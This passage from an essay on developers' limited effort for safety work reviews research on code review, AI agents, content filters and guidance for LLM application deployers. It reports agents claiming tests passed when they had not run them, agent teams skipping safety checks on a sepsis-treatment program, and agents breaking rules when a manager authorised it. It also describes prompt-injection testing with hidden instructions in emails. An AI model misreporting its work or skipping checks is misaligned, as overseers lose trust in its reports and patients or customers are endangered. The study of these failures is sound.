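| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share that received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The number of pull requests at the company tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. This is what we would expect if reviewers had a compliance budget, doing a fixed amount of careful reviewing and quickly approving everything else.

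Other explanations fit too. An AI tool had often reviewed the change as well, so a human comment may have become less useful, which by Herley's reasoning is a good reason to write fewer. Late in the study, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, which removed the human step whether or not reviewers had run out of effort.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence about security, because a missing permission check can go unnoticed for years, leaving nobody with a reason to reverse the change. The study also covered only one company, an unusually enthusiastic user of AI, and its developers chose when to start using the tools.

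Reviewers elsewhere report similar strain. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company, each of whom answered only some of the questions. Of those asked to compare their work with the time before AI-written code, 47% said they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. More pressure to review quickly was reported by 42%, and less by 13%. Reviewers who fall short of their own standard know what they are leaving out, so this is a knowledge-action gap, plausibly caused by lack of time.

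AI can also review code, but people in this survey who used it for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to try it. Most of those asked thought AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Both results could be true if the growth in changes to review outweighed the time saved on each one. Only about 9% of the people invited took part, and those under the most strain may have been more eager to answer, or too busy to.

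### Which safety work gets cheaper?

An agent should save the developer of the shop's chatbot the most effort where a program can check the result. Suppose she wants to know whether an email can trigger a refund. The agent can write 300 emails with hidden instructions, send them to a test copy of the chatbot and list every case in which the model tried to use the refund tool. She has to read only those cases, and she can rerun the saved test whenever the provider replaces the model.

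Testing for harmful advice takes more work because somebody has to judge the replies. Reading 300 replies at 30 seconds each takes two and a half hours, however quickly the agent wrote the questions. A second model could read them first, but a person would have to check a sample of its judgements.

An agent can also write a filter in minutes and propose test cases for it, but somebody still has to specify which refunds the shop allows. Writing the filter faster doesn't reduce the delay it adds or the number of good replies it blocks when badly tuned. If the shop left the filter off for those reasons, a coding agent changes little.

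### Do agents skip checks too?

A busy developer may leave the checking to the agent as well. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about this. It reports how agents handled open-source projects' rules on AI contributions. Without a reminder, the agents opened the file containing the rules in only 12 of 347 runs. Some also wrote that all tests had passed when they had not run a matching check.

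Agents can check even less when they work in teams. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting the 95% target meant catching at least 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so this would cost at least $1,445 per patient, and the agents had to choose between the safety target and the cost limit.

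In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

The teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on average. When the researchers controlled for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to 4 points. They call the teams' behavior diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others.

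Naming one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file, raised the teams' average score by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points. Telling every coder that it was responsible did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

These results cover only Claude models and tasks whose goals conflict. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were 3 to 17 points and skipped checks explained them less clearly. Another Claude model also labelled the agents' actions.

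The student who assumed that a company would have somebody else to handle security was leaving the problem to others in much the same way. Agents also respond to authority and cost. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports experiments in which compliance collapsed when a manager authorised a breach or the board had a policy on costs.

But none of this shows that agents have a compliance budget. The sepsis team had nine agents to do one agent's job, so a shortage of capacity is unlikely to explain its missing tests. Naming a safety lead gave one of the coders more work, yet the results improved. The agents seem to have kept to the parts they were assigned, which is usually what their users want. The problem looks more like a lack of authority or responsibility than a lack of effort.

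Experiments that pile up rules come closer to testing a budget. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models wrote short essays while following between 10 and 160 rules at once. By 80 rules, almost no essay satisfied all of them, according to *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a paper on how models behave under such loads. This sounds like a limit on total effort, but simple arithmetic could produce the same result. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time, regardless of how many others there are, the chance that it follows all 80 is

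0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 1.7%.

As with people, testing whether a model has a compliance budget would require researchers to add unrelated rules and check whether it breaks one particular rule more often. Even a clear increase wouldn't show whether the model had reached a limit on effort or had lost track of the rule.

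## What should safety guidance to deployers change if developers' effort is limited?

Coding agents can take over some of the work, but the shop's developer still has to decide what the chatbot may do and judge its replies. If she has only a few hours for that, writers of safety guidance should care which steps she drops. They can ask for less, turn protections on for her, give advice while she is writing the code, make someone responsible for safety, or make some steps compulsory. The evidence for these changes comes mostly from older security research, and none of it comes from an experiment on developers of LLM applications.

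| Proposal | Closest evidence | Does it concern developers of AI applications? |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten and rank the advice | Ratings of security advice by experts and the public | No |
| Switch protections on by default | A scan of servers that run AI models | Yes, but it was not an experiment |
| Put advice where developers write code | Experiments with Python and Android programmers | No |
| Name an owner for safety | Interviews with security staff, and an experiment on teams of AI agents | No |
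| Use contracts, enforcement and law | Microsoft's release approvals, and one suspended toymaker | Yes, but neither was an experiment |

### A shorter list, in order

Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, searched 1,264 online documents and found 374 different pieces of security advice for ordinary users, 205 of them offered by the US government alone. They then asked 1,586 members of the public how hard the advice was to follow, and 41 security professionals whether it worked. People thought they could follow most of it. The experts considered 89% of it effective, and between them placed 118 pieces among the top five things a user should do.

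That last figure is less surprising given that the experts rated about 38 pieces each on average, in batches of ten, rather than choosing five from the full list. But their estimates of how much each piece would reduce a user's risk didn't help much in ranking the advice either. Of the 49 pieces the public found hardest to follow, ten had a median estimated risk reduction of 50%, including using a password manager and unmounting encrypted disks. If those effects were independent, a person who followed all ten would cut her risk by 99.9%, which is hard to believe.

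Redmiles and colleagues argue that long, unranked lists of advice wear down people's compliance budgets and leave them to choose haphazardly which advice to follow. They did not measure these budgets, but they found that people more often reported following advice that seemed easy or important, as one would expect if both effort and perceived benefit matter. They want experts to measure which practices prevent harm and recommend only the smallest, most practical set.

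Publishers of guidance can withdraw advice, as they did with the rule that people should change their passwords regularly. British government guidance advised against the rule in 2015. *The problems with forcing regular password expiry* (2016), written by Emma W for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that people who have to change a password tend to pick a similar or weaker one, write it down, or forget it and need a reset. An attacker who knows the old password can often work out the new one. In the United States, NIST dropped routine changes in 2017, according to Biometric Update's *NIST finalizes digital ID guidelines, eliminates changing of passwords*. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) go further and forbid organisations that follow them from requiring periodic changes, but still require a change if there is evidence that someone has stolen the password.

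Research on the compliance budget contributed to the British decision. University College London wrote *Human-centred security policy* to show the influence of its own research, but it quotes NCSC staff who say that the compliance budget and shadow security studies were part of the evidence they started from.

The password-change rule was unusually easy to drop because it took effort and also made passwords worse. Most AI safety advice does at least some good, so publishers would have to withdraw useful advice to make room for better advice. These accounts also contain no evidence on whether employees put the effort they saved into other security rules, as the budget model predicts. Old advice also persists after its publisher withdraws it. In 2019, two years after NIST dropped the rule, all three experts who rated the advice to keep a password until somebody steals it called that advice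 harmful.

NIST also moved some of the work from millions of users to a much smaller number of programmers. In its current guidelines, it tells websites to check new passwords against a list of common ones, limit the number of guesses, and salt and hash the passwords they store. This is efficient as long as the programmers have time to do it.

A model provider could treat its own list of 10 to 14 steps the same way. It could begin its page with the few steps that matter most for a given kind of product, estimate roughly how long each takes, and put the rest in an appendix.

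A developer who stops after the short list may miss a rare but severe risk in the appendix. Rankings based on recorded incidents are especially likely to leave such risks off the short list, and would have left prompt injection out of OWASP's top ten. A provider could reduce this problem by sorting advice by what the product can do. A chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours needs few precautions. One that can issue refunds needs limits on that tool, and one that talks to children needs misuse tests even if its developer knows of no incidents.

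### Protection that is on from the start

The most direct way to save developers effort is to do the safety step for them. The main services that host AI models differ in how much of this they do.

| Service | General content filters for a new developer | Who can change them |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | On for prompts and replies | Any customer can adjust how strict they are, but needs approval to turn them partly or fully off |
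| Google's Gemini API | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later models | The developer can turn them on and choose how strict they are |
| Amazon Bedrock | Off until the customer creates a guardrail and attaches it | The customer |

Microsoft's default settings on Azure block text that its filters rate as medium severity or worse for hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm. They also check for jailbreaks in users' messages and for copyrighted text and code in replies. Only "managed" customers can apply for full control over the filters, and Microsoft is not accepting new customers into that group.

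Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default because it considers its models already safe enough for most uses (*Safety settings*). Developers cannot disable a second layer, which covers severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons (*Understand and configure safety settings*). The adjustable filters are also off by default for developers who reach the same models through Google's cloud business (*Safety and content filters*).

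Defaults probably have a large effect on which safeguards developers use. In the scan by Hou and colleagues, owners left Ollama, which requires no login by default, open to strangers far more often than most other programs. But a login rarely stops owners from using their own servers, whereas a content filter sometimes blocks honest customers.

In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, a developer describes a chatbot that was supposed to ask French speakers whether they preferred the formal or informal word for "you". Azure's filter blocked the question and labelled it medium-severity sexual content, although French is one of the eight languages in which Microsoft specifically trained and tested these filters. The developer had to find out why her chatbot had stopped and then adjust a filter she had never asked for. A default can therefore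 create work for developers, though one complaint doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

A default filter can also make a developer feel safer than she is. Azure's default settings check for attacks that a user types into the chat, but not for instructions hidden in emails or documents. The shop's developer could see that protection against prompt injection is on and conclude that nobody can trick the chatbot by email.

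Google's filters on the Gemini API block text based on how likely it is to be harmful, not how severe the harm would be. They can therefore let through a reply with a small chance of being very dangerous while blocking a mildly rude one. The filters in Google's cloud service also use severity by default, once a developer has switched them on.

Microsoft's choice isn't obviously better than Google's, since the provider's own protections made an extra filter unnecessary in Maiorano's test. Providers could compare the two fairly easily by switching the filters on for a random half of new accounts, then measuring how many harmful replies reach users, how many harmless ones the filters block, and how many developers turn the filters off.

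A default protection is easier to justify when it rarely gets in an honest customer's way. A software kit could let a new tool read data but not change it until the developer allows changes. It could also require a person to approve every refund unless the developer turns that off. The approvals would take employees' time, but the developer would notice and could choose which refunds to exempt. If she forgot about the setting, refunds would be slow, but employees could still stop fraudulent ones.

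### Advice at the moment of writing code

In the password experiments, many programmers who could protect passwords did so only when asked. A warning in their tools might have had the same effect. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) tested such a warning on Python programmers who had to encrypt some data and store the key. One group used an ordinary encryption library, and the other used a version that printed a red warning when a program worked but relied on a weak method. The warning pointed to the line of code, explained the danger and supplied safer code to paste in.

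The warning appeared in 11 cases, and in 8 of them the programmer ended up with secure code. In the group without warnings, only 1 of 22 comparable cases ended with secure code. Of all working solutions, including those where the warning did not apply, 50.7% were secure in the group with warnings and 26.9% in the group without them.

Eleven is a small number of cases, and the people who finished were unusually willing to take part. The researchers sent more than 38,000 invitations, paid nobody and analysed 53 participants. Of the 115 people who started with the modified library, 90 dropped out, compared with 34 of 62 in the ordinary group. Only five of the 90 had seen a warning, so the warnings probably weren't why they left, but the difference in dropout rates makes the overall percentages hard to compare. Participants had also read in the instructions that the app's users might be in danger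 and that someone might hack their devices, so everyone had some reason to think about security.

Nguyen, Wermke and colleagues took a similar approach in *A Stitch in Time*, with a tool that highlights insecure code in an Android programmer's editor and offers a quick fix. Gorski and colleagues report that people with the tool wrote significantly more secure code than people without it.

A kit for building LLM applications could detect when a developer puts a customer's words into the system prompt, or connects a refund tool without limits or approval, and warn her. Some of these warnings could be needless, because a refund tool without approval may be sensible if it can refund only $5. The Python warnings were never false alarms, since a weak encryption method is weak in every program. Developers who see many needless warnings will learn to ignore them, and Gorski and colleagues did not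 test what happens when people see the same warning for months. Also, no warning could show a developer that her misuse testing was too brief.

Developers also look for advice when they get stuck, and what they find affects their code. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment with 54 Android programmers, most of them students, who had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks. The researchers split them into four groups of 13 or 14. One group could use only Google's official Android documentation, another only Stack Overflow (a website where programmers answer each other's questions), and a third only two books. The fourth could use anything.

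| Sources allowed | Solutions that worked | Of those, secure |
|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 (86%) |
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 (51%) |
| Two books | 37 | 27 (73%) |
| Anything | 29 | 19 (66%) |

People who used the official documentation produced exactly as many secure, working solutions as people who used Stack Overflow. The documentation's percentages look better because its users more often failed to get the program working at all, and so produced fewer insecure solutions. An employer with a release date would not tolerate those failures for long, and would probably let its programmers use Stack Overflow. The books did better than either, which suggests that a source can be both practical and safe.

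The group with a free choice behaved much as the time version of the compliance budget predicts. The researchers had the impression, though they didn't measure it, that these participants read the official pages for a while but often pasted in code from Stack Overflow as the time limit approached. In the secure connection task, 20 participants mentioned security while they worked, and nine of them later gave up because the task seemed too difficult or slow for a study. Those nine knew that security mattered, and effort was at least part of the reason they stopped.

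Model providers should make the safe example the quickest one to get running. A sample chatbot could come with an ownership check, a limited refund tool and a saved set of injection tests. Many developers today would have a coding agent copy the sample instead of pasting it in themselves, so the provider should write it for both developers and agents.

### Someone whose job it is

Guidance could also ask each deployer to name one person who decides whether the product is safe enough to release. A small company can't have an approval board like Microsoft's, but it can list that person's name alongside its misuse tests.

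The name may achieve little by itself. *What Keeps People Secure is That They Met The Security Team* (Hielscher and Parkin, 2024) is based on interviews with 15 people at large European organisations whose full-time job was to make colleagues more aware of security. These managers judged their success by employees' interest and feedback, which don't show whether employees behaved more securely. When employees wanted to follow the training but couldn't, the managers had few ways to help. These managers at least worked on awareness full-time, whereas earlier research cited in the paper found that about 90% of awareness managers in US government agencies did the job part-time.

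A safety owner at the shop would need enough time to run the tests and the authority to delay a release. The safety lead who helped the teams of AI agents in the experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues could change any file and did not risk losing a job. A junior developer with the same title but no authority would mainly be someone to blame. The rest of the team might also stop looking for problems once safety was her job.

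Naming an owner seems most useful for work that recurs after launch, because nobody is waiting for it. Examples are reading users' reports and rerunning the injection tests when the provider retires the model. For a founder who works alone, the guidance could suggest setting a date in the calendar instead.

### Rules where the harm falls on others

If a shop loses little when its chatbot leaks a customer's address, a shorter list of safety steps and a better warning may not persuade it to spend even an hour preventing such leaks. In that case, someone outside the shop has to give it a reason to do so.

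Model providers could do so through their contracts. *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says*, a press release from the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, describes a review of the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. Six months after the think tank had recommended changes to protect people who use products built on these companies' models, none of the six had made them. Its priorities were ways for users to report problems, content safety tools, standard safety reports, and fuller documentation for deployers. Fuller documentation could make matters worse if providers simply published more pages.

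OpenAI's suspension of the maker of the Kumma teddy bear led to quick repairs, but it came only after a consumer group had tested the toy. A provider could act earlier by asking for the results of a short misuse test before it gives full access to companies whose products are for children or can move money. Microsoft's rule on Azure filters is a useful model because only companies that want less protection have to do the extra work of applying for it.

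The European Union's AI Act has banned certain practices since 2 February 2025, including exploiting a person's age in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since 2 August 2025 it has required companies that release new general-purpose models, except some open-source ones, to give technical information to businesses that build on those models. Since 2 August 2026 it has required chatbot makers to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.

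None of these duties requires the shop to test for misuse. The Act requires risk management and testing only for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, and not for ordinary customer-service chatbots. The EU's data protection law comes closer, because it requires companies to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk, taking cost into account. A shop that lets one customer read another's orders would struggle to argue that it had met that requirement.

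More legal duties would add work, and companies might do only the minimum, as some did on privacy in the study by Lee and colleagues. For example, a token test would satisfy a vague duty to carry out "misuse testing". Paperwork is also a much greater burden for small firms. A form that takes 40 hours would use up a founder's full working week but a negligible share of Microsoft's staff time. The AI Act limits fines for small companies to the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, but that limit doesn't reduce the time they spend on paperwork.

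Lawmakers can avoid some of this by requiring measures that an inspector can check quickly. For example, an inspector with two test accounts can find out in minutes whether one customer can see another's order. It is much harder to tell whether a written risk assessment made anyone safer.

### Ten hours before launch

Suppose the shop's team has ten hours left for safety work before it launches the chatbot. The numbers in this table are invented. Each harm estimate covers only harm that the steps above it would miss. The last column covers only the shop's own losses.

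| Step | Hours | Harm prevented per month | Harm prevented per hour of work | Shop's own losses prevented per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that an order belongs to the customer | 1 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $100 |
| Make refunds wait for a person's approval | 2 | $3,000 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Test emails with hidden instructions and fix what fails | 2 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $350 |
| Continue the same tests | 2 | $800 | $400 | $150 |
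| Set up a general output filter | 3 | $900 | $300 | $250 |
| Add a way to report bad replies | 2 | $400 | $200 | $150 |
| Write a filter for false promises | 5 | $750 | $150 | $140 |

If the team works down the table, it finishes the first five steps in exactly ten hours and prevents $9,700 of harm a month. If it started with the two filters and the reporting button instead, it would also use ten hours but would prevent only about $2,050 a month, or somewhat more because the filters would catch some of the harm that the skipped steps would have prevented. It would then be like the clerk who followed three minor rules and had no time left to encrypt her files, and a ranked list would help it more than extra hours.

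Suppose the provider switches the general filter on by default. The team then needs to spend only one hour on the filter instead of three, to check that it isn't blocking ordinary questions, and can use the other two to add the reporting button. The total rises to $10,100, a small gain for a team that was already careful. A founder who would have done nothing gains more, because the filter prevents some harm without any work from her.

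A legal duty matters most if the shop cares only about its own losses. Checking who owns an order then drops from the team's first priority to its last, because customers bear nearly all the harm. If the launch is brought forward, the team skips that check first. A law requiring the check makes it the first priority again, and the check takes an hour of the team's time.

A badly designed law could instead reduce the harm a team prevents. Suppose it required a written risk assessment that takes four hours and prevents $200 of harm a month. The team would have six hours left, enough for the first three steps and one more hour of testing. It would prevent $8,600 of harm in total, $1,100 less than without the law.

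The table also shows how a ranking can mislead when a harm is rare. If the shop sells camping stoves, the chatbot might tell someone to use one inside a closed tent. Suppose that three hours of testing would halve the chance of a death, and that a death counts as $10 million of harm. If the chance without testing is 1 in 10,000 per month, the test prevents $500 of expected harm a month, or about $167 per hour of work, and the team skips it. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the test prevents about $1,667 per hour of work and ranks second.

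A single shop could run for decades without learning which figure is right. A thousand similar shops would together have about one death a month at the higher rate and about one a year at the lower, so a model provider or a regulator is much more likely to find out. Until one of them does, it makes sense for guidance to put a brief test for deadly advice on the short list for any shop that sells something dangerous.
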